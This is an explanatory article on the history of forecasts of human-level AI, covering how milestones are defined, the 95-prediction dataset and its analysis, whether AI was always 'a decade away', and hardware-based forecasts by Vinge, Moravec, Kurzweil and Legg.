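# Did anyone warn that advanced AI was coming soon? The record of AI timeline forecasts and the belief that it was always "a decade away"

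## What was being forecast, and what counts as a warning

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some stated level of ability. People have made such forecasts since the field got its name in the 1950s, and for most of that time they were trying to predict when a machine would be able to do whatever a human mind can do. Progress towards that was slow for decades and then, from about 2020, very fast. Some people now say that nobody saw the change coming, because human-level AI was always "a decade away", while others say that plenty of people warned of it and few listened.

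That argument conflates three claims: that some people warned in advance, that most discussion assumed advanced AI was far off, and that measured trends, such as those in computing power, already implied it would come soon.

Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. A few researchers may have warned on a hunch, without a trend to support it, and been lucky. The trends may have been in published charts for years without anyone extending them and giving a warning. And if newspapers had promised thinking machines every year for half a century, most discussion would not have assumed a distant date, and a sound warning in 2015 would have been hard to distinguish from those promises. One engineer's accurate prediction therefore does not show what the profession believed, and a survey of the profession cannot establish whether the data supported its view.

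### The events people had in mind

Much of the confusion comes from the lack of an agreed test for artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which usually means AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), lists eight definitions of AGI and closely related concepts. The definition in OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work", without specifying which work counts or how much of it is "most". Under another definition, researchers score models on ten domains of human cognition. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent.

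Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, prefers to avoid the term AGI. In her newsletter, *Rising Tide*, Toner (2025) mostly writes "human-level AI", because a vaguer phrase at least prompts people to ask "human-level at what?" The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, defends AGI as a useful term while it is still far off. He compares it to a cloud on a mountainside, which hikers in the valley can see and plan for, although they cannot name the step at which they walked into it. In his view, we are already at the cloud's blurred edge. An article in *Nature* in February 2026 argued that existing systems qualify as AGI, and Ord, who sets the bar a little higher, accepts that this is debatable.

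Surveys of AI researchers tend to use a different term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In the large surveys of 2022 and 2023, it meant the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The instructions added "Think feasibility, not adoption". This is a very high standard, as the writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI Impacts Survey*, since it covers physical as well as intellectual tasks. An older survey, by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, used the same name for machines able to do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person, a much lower standard. The two definitions are easy to confuse. Sarma and colleagues, who had language models draft most of their text, at one point attach the older wording to the newer survey's figures.

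In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI by its effects, as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. A machine that could match people at everything might not meet this definition for years if hardly anyone used it. Sarma and colleagues therefore distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is widely used and when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or security. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide productivity gains. Such lags may be a poor guide to AI, since ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Even so, a computer scientist who says "AGI by 2030" and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right, because they are forecasting different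 stages.

The time horizon is a newer and more modest target. It is the length of task that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate, unless the forecaster names another rate, and length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. At the end of 2025 the longest measured horizon on software tasks was about five hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by a staff member of METR, which developed the measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that the test tasks are "cleaner" than real paid work, so a five-hour horizon does not mean that a model can take over any five hours of an engineer's week. The scale has no endpoint, so anyone who uses it to forecast AGI must also assume how long a horizon would be enough.

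The dates people attach to these targets show how far apart the targets are. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, make separate forecasts for several milestones. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines one of these, the Automated Coder.

| What has to happen | Who gave the forecast | Median date |
|---|---|---|
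| An AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software (Automated Coder) | Kokotajlo, start of 2026, from the AI Futures Project | late 2029 |
| AI is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Kokotajlo, early 2026, as Ord reports | 2030 |
| AI doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress, and could take over the world if its aims were wrong | Ord, 2026 | 2038 |
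| AI fully automates remote work | Ege Erdil, co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, as Ord reports | 2045 |
| Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers (HLMI) | AI researchers, 2023 survey, from Sarma and colleagues | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour | AI researchers, same survey | 2116 |

Ord thinks one could argue that AGI is already here, but his median for transformative AI is twelve years away. Someone quoting him could make him look like an extreme optimist about speed or a moderate sceptic, depending on which term they chose. In the last two rows, the medians for machines that can do every task and machines that can do every job are 69 years apart. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do all the tasks should be able to do all the jobs. Most of the gap must come from how the researchers framed the question.

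Even one person's forecast for a single target may not be stable. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), the researcher Ajeya Cotra recalled that in 2020 her median forecast for transformative AI had been about 2050, but that she would have given "meaningfully different numbers" on different days and with different framings.

### A year is a summary of a spread

A median forecast is the date by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not. For AI, it is often later than the most likely single year, or mode, because forecasters give some probability to much later dates. In early 2026, Kokotajlo considered 2028 the most likely year for expert-level AI, but he gave only a 27 percent chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and he put an 80 percent chance on arrival between 2027 and some time after 2050.

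Readers easily confuse a forecaster's most likely year with their median. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people in 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. By then, many news outlets had reported the title as a prediction. Anyone who judges the forecasters by the title when 2027 ends will be assessing a claim they did not make.

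### Four tests for a warning

A statement counts as a warning here only if it was dated, public, specific enough to be wrong, and made before the event it concerns. Requiring a date and publication excludes predictions that people recalled or claimed only afterward. A private email may be excellent evidence of what its writer believed, but people who never saw it could not have acted on it.

Specificity is the most important test of whether a forecast counts as a warning. "Machines will one day surpass us" can't be proved wrong, so its author deserves little credit if it comes true. *AI 2027*, by contrast, made numerical predictions that anyone could check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the quantitative measures had run at roughly 65 percent of the scenario's pace, which they raised to about 75 percent with data up to July 2026.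 The scenario predicted faster progress than occurred, but it still passes the test because readers could measure the error.

A warning can only be judged early or late relative to a specific event. Someone who said in 2023 that chatbots would soon be useful was late for ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, but could still have been early for the research agents of 2026.

Many of the statements in the record are probabilities, which are hard to judge one at a time. Toner recalls an 8,500-word post from 2016 defending a greater than 10 percent chance of advanced AI by 2036. Whether or not advanced AI arrives by then, the outcome alone won't show if that estimate was right. A large batch of such forecasts can be scored, since about one in ten of the events should happen. It seems fair to call the post a warning, because it asserted a risk large enough to prepare for, but it would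 be unfair to cite it later as a prediction that AI was coming.

### Dates and mechanisms

A forecast may name a date, such as AGI by 2040, or a mechanism, such as larger models continuing to improve when trained on more data with more computing power. People often make both kinds of forecast at once and get only one right. In March 2025 Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers, argued that four drivers of progress would keep working through 2028. These were pretraining (the first and broadest stage of training), reinforcement learning (training by reward), letting models compute for longer before they answer, and software that lets a model act in many steps as an agent. Todd (2026) reviewed this forecast in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. All four drivers had kept working so far, but his figures for what models would be able to do by the end of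 2026 were too low.

Mechanism forecasts are better evidence than final dates of whether anyone understood what was happening, because observers can check them year by year. AI that matches people at everything has not arrived, so every final date that has passed was too early, and later dates can't be scored yet. A tally of settled AGI predictions would therefore contain only overly optimistic ones, however well forecasters had done overall.

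### When the date itself moves

The charge that AI was always a decade away is about successive forecasts. It can be measured by forecast drift, which is the number of years a predicted date moves divided by the number of calendar years that have passed.

- In 2000 a forecaster says 2020, and in 2010 she says 2030: the date moved ten years in ten, so the drift is 1.
- In 2000 another forecaster says 2020, and in 2010 he says 2015: the date moved back five years in ten, so the drift is −0.5.

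A drift of 1 means the forecast date stays the same number of years away. A drift of 0 means the date doesn't change, and a negative drift means it moves earlier. Recent drifts are far below 0. The survey median for HLMI went from 2060 in 2022 to 2047 in 2023, a drift of −13. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for AGI went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, a drift of roughly −6, though Sarma and colleagues note that the site's criteria set a lower bar than many definitions of AGI.

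A drift of 1 can be reasonable, even though it looks foolish. Suppose a forecaster thinks that each year AI has a 5 percent chance of arriving if it hasn't already. Her median is then about 13.5 years away, because 0.95 to the power of 13.5 is about one half. If a year passes without AI arriving and she learns nothing new, her median is still 13.5 years away, so her drift is exactly 1. The mistake, if there is one, is keeping the 5 percent estimate while evidence of progress accumulates. Drift can also mislead when it is measured over a short interval. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months of 2026, after previously moving later.

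### What "short" used to mean

The meaning of "short timelines" changed as the forecast dates did. Toner's essay "'Long' timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short", published on 1 April 2025, describes the debate before ChatGPT. People with "short timelines" thought there was a real chance of extremely advanced AI within their lifetimes, perhaps in as little as 10 or 20 years, and that preparation should begin because it could take that long. Their opponents saw no evidence that such AI would arrive in the next 30 years, and wanted attention on existing harms such as bias and surveillance. Toner thinks this was a sensible disagreement, whoever was right.

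By 2025, "short" and "long" timelines both meant fewer years than they once had. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected AI resembling a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. According to Ord, many people known for long timelines were talking of human-level AI in 10 or 20 years. A forecast of "twenty years" made in 2015 and one of "ten years" made in 2025 both point to 2035, yet the first counted as short and the second as long. Comparing forecasts from different years therefore requires converting them to calendar dates.

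The slide did not happen everywhere. One reader of Toner's essay replied that it described people in technology circles, and recalled a room of computational physicists who laughed when asked whether AI might soon do their jobs and answered "not in our lifetimes". This is a single anecdote, but it is a fair objection to claims about what "everyone now thinks". Among forecasters who follow AI closely, the scale has kept shrinking. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, wrote in November 2026 that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, collected similar revisions that month and included a section on the many sceptics.

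### A brief chronology

- 1956: John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and others hold a summer workshop on "artificial intelligence" at Dartmouth College, the usual starting date of the field.
- 1960s: Several of the founders expect human-level machines within a generation.
- 1965: The statistician I. J. Good describes an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design still better machines.
- 1973: James Lighthill's critical report prompts deep cuts to British AI research.
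- Late 1980s: The market for specialised AI computers collapses, and funders retreat again.
- 1997: IBM's Deep Blue beats the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov.
- 2012: A neural network trained on graphics chips wins a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin.
- 2016: DeepMind's AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of Go.
- 2017: Google researchers publish the transformer, the design behind later language models.
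- 2020: OpenAI researchers publish scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing power, and the company presents GPT-3.
- 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT at the end of November.
- 2025: METR introduces the time horizon in March, and by December the longest one it has measured is nearly five hours.
- February 2026: OpenAI describes a new coding model as "instrumental in creating itself".
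- November 2026: METR estimates that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, with most of the speed-up due to AI.
- December 2026: AI completes software tasks that take a specialist hours and speeds up AI research, but no system yet matches people at everything, and AI companies still rely on human researchers.

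## Was AI always "a decade away"? The record of published predictions

People who say that advanced AI is always the same distance away do not agree on the distance. Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off* (2025) put it at a few years, complaining that the industry keeps promising breakthroughs "right around a corner it never seems to turn". *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* quotes Nick Bostrom calling twenty years "the sweet spot for prognosticators of radical change". "Platt's Law", which *Timelines to Transformative AI* mentions as a reason for caution, puts the figure at thirty. If any of these versions is right, a large collection of dated forecasts should cluster around that distance.

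### The collection of 95 predictions

The best-known collection comes from the Singularity Institute, a Californian non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It paid researchers Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature for predictions about AI. They found 257 made since 1950, including philosophical arguments that machines could never think. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed the 95 that gave some kind of date for human-level AI.

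Very few of the 95 predictions stated a median. *AI timeline prediction data* lists the rules Armstrong used to reduce each one to a single year. If a forecaster named a year with a 50 percent chance, Armstrong used that year. For a range he used the midpoint, and for a group of experts the median expert. He didn't adjust the dates of predictions for partial AI or for AI far beyond human level, because the two kinds were about equally common. He invited readers to make their own estimates. The list includes his own 2007 forecast of AI in 2207, which he said he no longer believed.

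These rules could change a forecast considerably. "Within thirty years" means thirty years if it is read as a deadline, but fifteen if it is read as a range starting today and recorded at its midpoint. AI Impacts, a research project that later cleaned up the data, notes in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* that "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" could be recorded fifty years apart, although the speakers probably meant much the same. Some of the forecasts of around twenty years may therefore be longer ones that the midpoint rule cut in half.

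With that caveat, the most common answer was 16 to 25 years, given in 34 of the 95 forecasts (36 percent). *AI timeline predictions*, Armstrong's first account of the data, reports that half of the forecasts fell 15 to 30 years ahead once he excluded those more than 75 years away. The 15 forecasts that had already failed by 2012 had placed AI about as far ahead as the others had. Armstrong and Sotala thought it likely that recent forecasters were making the same mistakes as their predecessors.

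The early forecasts make opinion at the time look more uniform than it was. Before the 1990s, nobody in the collection named a date more than fifty years away, because pessimists tended to say that AI was impossible, which left no date to plot on a graph. Later pessimists were more willing to say "in a century or two", so their views do appear.

### The spreadsheet error

The 2012 paper also concluded, more damagingly, that experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from amateurs', but this conclusion came from a misread spreadsheet. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) repeated the claim, which gave people who wanted to ignore AI researchers' views on AI a reason to do so.

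Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. Several columns recorded how each person had arrived at a date, and one was labeled "expert authority". As far as Grace could tell, it covered both experts who gave a hunch without reasons and outsiders who relied on what experts had told them. It had 62 entries, the number of experts in the 2012 paper, and the remaining 33 matched the number of non-experts. Sotala suggested that this column must have been mistaken for a record of who was an expert, and both he and Armstrong accepted the correction.

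Five people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good, were on both sides of the comparison because they had given reasons on one occasion but not on another. The AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter counted as non-experts, while Brad Darrach, a journalist at *Life* magazine, counted as an expert. Grace found only about ten obviously doubtful entries of this kind, so the label partly tracked expertise, but too loosely to support the paper's conclusion.

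Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by occupation. The table shows his results, along with the median dates that AI Impacts calculated from forecasts made since 2000.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead | Median date, forecasts since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
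| Everyone else | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

The groups are small, with six to sixteen forecasts each since 2000, but researchers who set out to build AGI were twice as likely as other AI researchers to name a date 10 to 25 years away. They may have known more. People who expect AGI soon also probably choose to work on it more often, and AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* estimates that such selection shifts experts' dates by decades. Publication also selects for early dates, because people who expect no major developments soon rarely write books saying so. Similar people give dates roughly a decade later in surveys than in published predictions.

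The correction does not affect the clustering of forecasts, which never depended on who was an expert. The cluster now looks flatter, though, because the window that holds 36 percent of forecasts is wider in Armstrong's new analysis than it was in 2012.

Some evidence also suggests that the predicted wait for AI stays the same. AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey summaries and repeated forecasts by the same person within ten years, added a few missing forecasts, and ended up with 65. The predicted wait was about the same in forecasts made before and after 2000. But most of the 65 were made within twenty years of one another, which is a short period for judging whether the wait was always the same. The six forecasts from before 1980 were all shorter than the overall median of 30 years. If the typical wait had never changed, the chance of that would be one in 64. So the early forecasters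 were probably more optimistic than later ones.

### How many people said ten years?

Forecasts of "about ten years" must be a minority in this collection. The median of Armstrong's 95 dates is 2030, and he had the data by 2012, so at least half of the forecasts were for at least 18 years ahead. Many of the others were also for well over ten years ahead, such as 1960s forecasts for the 1980s.

*Timeline of AI timelines*, a list of dated predictions on a public wiki, is less systematic, but its entries are easier to count. Eight of them are forecasts by named individuals, from Alan Turing in 1950 to Elon Musk in 2023. Only Musk's two forecasts were for less than fifteen years ahead. In 2022 he expected AGI by 2029, and in 2023 he expected AI to surpass the smartest human within three years. The others range from fifteen years, for a one-in-ten chance, to well over fifty. The list also includes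 a 2016 poll in which none of the 80 senior AI researchers who replied expected superintelligence within ten years.

Some forecasters did predict a ten-year wait. Armstrong and Sotala cite J. Storrs Hall's 2011 prediction that AIs would be replacing scientists and other thinking professions within a decade. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that John McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the aim of building a fully intelligent machine in ten years, though Moravec was writing 25 years later. But "two or three decades away" describes what forecasters usually said much better than "a decade away".

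### When the optimism was, and what it was about

A count of forecasts is weak evidence about years when hardly anyone made them. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), then at Open Philanthropy, read several histories of the field and tracked down the original sources of many well-known predictions. He concluded that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts seem to have discussed it as a medium-term possibility, partly because researchers remembered how the field's early promises had turned out. For the years from 1971 to 1992, the collection has only three individual forecasts of human-level AI. Two were by Moravec and one was by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extended trends in computing power to the point where machines might match the brain.

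Those two decades included the largest AI boom before the present one. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, mostly because of expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow task. One of them configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 saved the company an estimated $40 million a year. Muehlhauser doubts that many people saw these programs as the beginning of general intelligence. He does find exceptions, such as a 1982 article in *Fortune* that opened with a comparison between machine intelligence and the Industrial Revolution and the question of whether a breakthrough was near. But the rest of the article described how researchers struggled with even simple programs, and it ended with a warning about exaggeration.

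Senior researchers were nervous about the boom while it lasted. The term "AI winter" comes from a panel they held in 1984, where the moderator, Drew McDermott, said that expectations might be too high and that this could end in disaster. People who followed AI in the 1980s heard many commercial promises, but they heard very few experts say that a machine as clever as a human was ten years away.

Muehlhauser also looked at who made the 65 forecasts in the cleaned collection. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists who had met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that the writer Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. Together these make up about 70 percent of the collection. The collectors worked for MIRI, and one of its founders, Eliezer Yudkowsky, belonged to the group of futurists. Most of Kruel's interviews appeared on a website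 that MIRI had created. Muehlhauser suspects that people with other contacts, such as in machine learning, might have found a rather different set of forecasts. The peak at 15 to 25 years may reflect the views of one community in the 1990s and 2000s as much as those of AI researchers in general.

### The famous quotations

Most people who say that AI has always been just around the corner are thinking of a few quotations from the 1950s and 1960s. In one of the bolder ones, from 1957, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon said that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. It took forty. But he set no such deadline for machines that could handle the whole range of problems open to the human mind, which he placed only in a "visible future".

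Simon's best-known prediction, made in 1960, was that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Many writers date it to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book, which moves his deadline from 1980 to 1985. Muehlhauser points out that the passage is about how people and machines would divide work. Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs that involve rough physical surroundings, some kinds of unstructured problem-solving, and face-to-face service. Comparative advantage depends on relative cost, so people can keep it even in work that machines are able to do. Simon therefore seems to have meant that machines would be able to do all human work, but that it would not always pay to use them. His forecast was very bold, and it was wrong, but it did not claim that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

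In 1967, Marvin Minsky wrote that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved. This was a clear public forecast, and it failed, but its deadline was in the 1990s rather than ten years away.

The quotation closest to "a decade away" is the least reliable. In November 1970 *Life* published Darrach's article "Meet Shaky, the first electronic person", about a mobile robot at Stanford. In it Minsky predicts a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. According to Darrach, other researchers thought this a little optimistic and said fifteen. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Bertram Raphael, who worked on the robot and had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the article's quotations were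 imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach also misspelt the robot's name, Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He suggested that the robot could work on the moon for months at a time, though according to the historian Daniel Crevier it could barely get down a straight corridor.

Minsky may still have said something similar. He later claimed to have shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent machine would take between four and four hundred years, but Muehlhauser could trace Minsky's use of that line only to 1981. Minsky denied the quotation in Darrach's article at once, and the article has many errors, so the quotation is poor evidence of what the field believed. The article is nevertheless among the 95 predictions, in the column that Armstrong and Sotala took for a list of experts.

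Other scientists of the period were much more cautious, and some were more eminent than Simon or Minsky. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines cleverer than people were "a long way in the future". At a 1961 panel, Minsky offered to bet that an IBM computer of the day could eventually learn to read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, the director of research at Bell Labs, asked, "Will I live so long?" Most early papers on AI contain nothing about how soon human-level machines might arrive. Muehlhauser thinks the sceptics may have had less reason to write their opinions down.

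### I. J. Good's moving date

The forecasts that cluster at twenty years came from different people, so they do not show that anyone's date kept moving. To check that, one has to follow a single forecaster, and Good is a convenient case because he returned to the question four times in eleven years.

| Year | Good's forecast | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" in 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½ | 13 to 30 |
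| 1962 | An explosion in machine-driven science in 1978 | 16 |
| 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine", more probably than not before 2000 | up to 35 |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine around 1994, give or take ten years | 24 |

He called the date of 1962 a guess and gave a scenario to go with it. Someone would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spend many times as much on one that matched a human baby, and then educate it until it could design a better machine. He put the cost at about $500 million, within a factor of ten either way.

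Between 1962 and 1970, Good's predicted date for AI moved from 1978 to 1994, a drift of 2 years per calendar year. His forecast went from 16 years ahead to 24. Had it stayed at 16, his 1970 date would have been 1986. The drift depends heavily on the starting year. Counting from 1959, when the middle of his range was 1979, the date moved 15 years in 11, a drift of about 1.4. The ten-year margin he gave in 1970 also means the drift since 1962 could be as low as 0.75 or as high as 3.25.

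A forecaster's distance should grow like this if they are learning that the problem is harder than it looked. Other forecasters kept the same date. Kurzweil called 2029, his date for a computer that passes the Turing test (in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation), one of his "key (and consistent) predictions", which is a drift of 0. The cleaned collection is poor evidence of how common each pattern was, because AI Impacts deliberately removed most repeated forecasts by the same person.

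### Just in time for the forecaster?

Some people suspect that forecasters tend to predict that a wonderful technology will arrive just before they die, in time to save them. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* proposed this as the "Maes-Garreau law" in 2007, naming it after Pattie Maes, a researcher at MIT, and the writer Joel Garreau. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* traces the idea to a story that Maes had collected public predictions of when people would be able to copy their minds into computers, and found that each date matched the year the forecaster would turn seventy. The roboticist Rodney Brooks told this story and Kelly passed it on, but nobody kept the data.

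Forecasts of human-level AI do not follow the law, which predicts that dates will cluster around the year of the forecaster's death. Armstrong and Sotala found 55 forecasts for which they could estimate that year, and only 12 of them (22 percent) fell within five years of it. This is hardly more than chance, since about 17 percent would fall there if the dates were spread evenly over the thirty years on either side of death. An earlier version of the test found 6 of 37 forecasts within the same range.

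If everyone expected AI at the end of their own life, older people would predict it sooner than younger people, and age would correlate strongly and negatively with the number of years predicted. In the AI Impacts data, the correlation is −0.017, which is practically zero. AI Impacts suggests that the law may still apply to mind-copying, which offers an obvious hope of escaping death, but not to human-level AI, which would not save anyone directly. Many people probably do expect AI within their lifetime, but anyone under fifty who says "twenty years" fits that description, whether or not they are thinking about death.

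Forecasters may also have had a career motive. Predicting AI in twenty years makes their work seem important, and they will probably have retired before anyone can check the prediction. The peak at 15 to 25 years fits this explanation, but it would also fit honest forecasters who had little evidence and chose a round number.

### Karpathy's decade

The best-known person to have explicitly said "a decade" is Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later ran the team behind Tesla's self-driving software. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, released on 17 October 2025, he said that AGI was about ten years away. AI companies had been calling 2025 the year of agents, but Karpathy thought it would take a decade. His test was whether employers would use an agent as they would an employee or an intern. He said nobody did, because agents could not retain what they learned from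 one day to the next, were clumsy at operating a computer, and still had gaps in their reasoning. He believed these problems could be fixed, but with difficulty. He based the ten-year estimate on intuition from about fifteen years in the field rather than on a model.

His time at Tesla strongly influenced this view. A car that drives itself perfectly in a demonstration may be many years from being a product, because each further "nine" of reliability, from 90 percent to 99 and then to 99.9, takes about as much work as the one before. He expected the same of software agents wherever mistakes have serious consequences. He also thought poorly of reinforcement learning as it was then practised, because when a model reaches the right answer, the method typically rewards every step, including the mistaken ones.

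Many people took the interview as sceptical about AI. Karpathy replied on social media that his timelines were five to ten times longer than those heard at an AI party in San Francisco, but still optimistic compared with those of people who dismissed the technology. He said that ten years should count as a bullish forecast for AGI. It is bullish by the standards of the older record, since it is shorter than most of the 95 predictions. In a July 2026 interview, Toby Ord said that AGI could easily be more than a decade away (Wiblin, 2026).

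Karpathy's forecast points to about 2035. If in 2030 he still predicts a date ten years away, his forecast will fit the saying that AI is always "a decade away", but one interview can't show whether he will. His reasons can be tested much sooner. An agent that remembered last week's instructions, and that a company would choose over an intern, would be evidence against his view.

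## Named people who forecast rapid progress, and those who doubted it

Most of the 95 predictions give a date with little argument. A few people published their reasoning, and until about 2010 they usually based it on the falling cost of computing.

### Forecasts from computer hardware

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made the best-known forecast of rapid progress at a NASA symposium in March 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He acknowledged an objection from Charles Platt, for whom Platt's Law is named, that AI enthusiasts had been making similar claims for thirty years. Vinge therefore added calendar dates, writing that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005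 or after 2030.

Vinge relied mostly on the steady improvement of hardware. He expected the software to take many false starts, so machines would pass the brain in raw power some time before they matched its intelligence. He said the forecast could fail if single neurons did far more computing than most people believed. The machines of 1992 might then be ten billion times less powerful than a brain, and hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design of such complex chips. The fastest computers kept improving after that. The thirty years he gave for superhuman intelligence ran out in 2023 without such a machine, but his outer limit of 2030 is still four years away.

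In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Hans Moravec estimated that, at the rate prices were falling, a $1,000 computer would match the brain's computing power in the 2020s. He started from the retina, which detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take 100 trillion. As a check, he noted that Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov with chips equivalent to about a thirtieth of that power, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess.

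This was a good forecast of hardware. In 2025 Nvidia began selling a $2,000 graphics card (roughly $1,000 in 1998 money) that performs about 100 trillion arithmetic operations a second. Moravec was wrong, though, that AI would have to wait for cheap hardware. He thought nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar computer to imitate one human when real humans were so plentiful, but OpenAI spent more than $100 million on training GPT-4.

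In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec expected robots to start rivalling people by 2050. Anyone who credits him with predicting human-level AI for the 2020s has confused his hardware forecast with his forecast for intelligence.

Moravec had changed his dates before. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled thinking in 1974 that a trillion operations a second would be enough to match the brain, and that an Apollo-scale effort could deliver that in about ten years. By the end of the 1970s his estimate was twenty years, with funding like that of weapons laboratories. In his 1988 book *Mind Children* he no longer assumed special funding, and predicted a $10,000 computer with ten trillion operations a second by about 2020 or 2030. His estimate of the brain's power rose a hundredfold between 1974 and 1998, but faster falls in computer prices offset the later part of that rise.

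Ray Kurzweil extended similar curves and has forecast human-level AI for 2029 since *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass a Turing test by then. Under the terms of the bet, three judges each question every candidate for two hours. Researchers in San Diego reported in 2025 that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 percent of five-minute conversations. That test is much easier than the one in the bet, but the result makes 2029 look less eccentric than it did in 1999. Kurzweil's record on smaller matters is poor. Volunteers recruited by Stuart Armstrong graded the 1999 book's forecasts for 2019 and marked just over half as plainly false.

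### Shane Legg's 2028

On Halloween 2009, Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind the following year, gave a talk on machine superintelligence to about fifty people at Birkbeck College in London. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) described the talk's last slide, which set out a "vision of the early 2020's". Two months later, in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) wrote that for ten years he had predicted roughly human-level AGI in 2025. When he worked out his beliefs more carefully, he still found 2025 the most likely year, but his mean was 2028. He put 90 percent of the probability between 2018 and 2036. The median of a distribution of that shape lies between the mode and the mean, at about 2027.

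Legg thought computing power would soon stop being the obstacle. He expected the fastest supercomputer to reach 10^18 operations a second by 2020, which happened in 2022. The remaining problem was finding the right algorithms, and he looked to neuroscience for clues. The brain appeared to learn from reward in much the same way as a known family of reinforcement learning methods, which he took as a hint that AGI could be built around them. The hard part was replacing the cortex, but Legg guessed that within ten years researchers would develop learned models powerful enough to do it. He listed several candidates, including deep belief networks, an early form of deep learning. Today's systems aren't based on any of the designs he listed, but they are large learned models trained partly by reward.

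The researcher Carl Shulman objected in the comments that people with comparable expertise disagreed, so Legg needed a good reason to be 90 percent sure of such a narrow window. Legg answered that the few people he knew who followed neuroscience, AGI and computing trends together gave similar dates, but conceded that they were probably a biased sample. Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, as someone who strongly disagreed, and Legg replied that he hoped Tenenbaum was right.

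At the end of 2011, Legg kept his earlier dates and added a nearer prediction: an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned. No such system existed by the end of 2019. DeepMind's Gato, which handled images, text and a robot arm but not sound, appeared in 2022.

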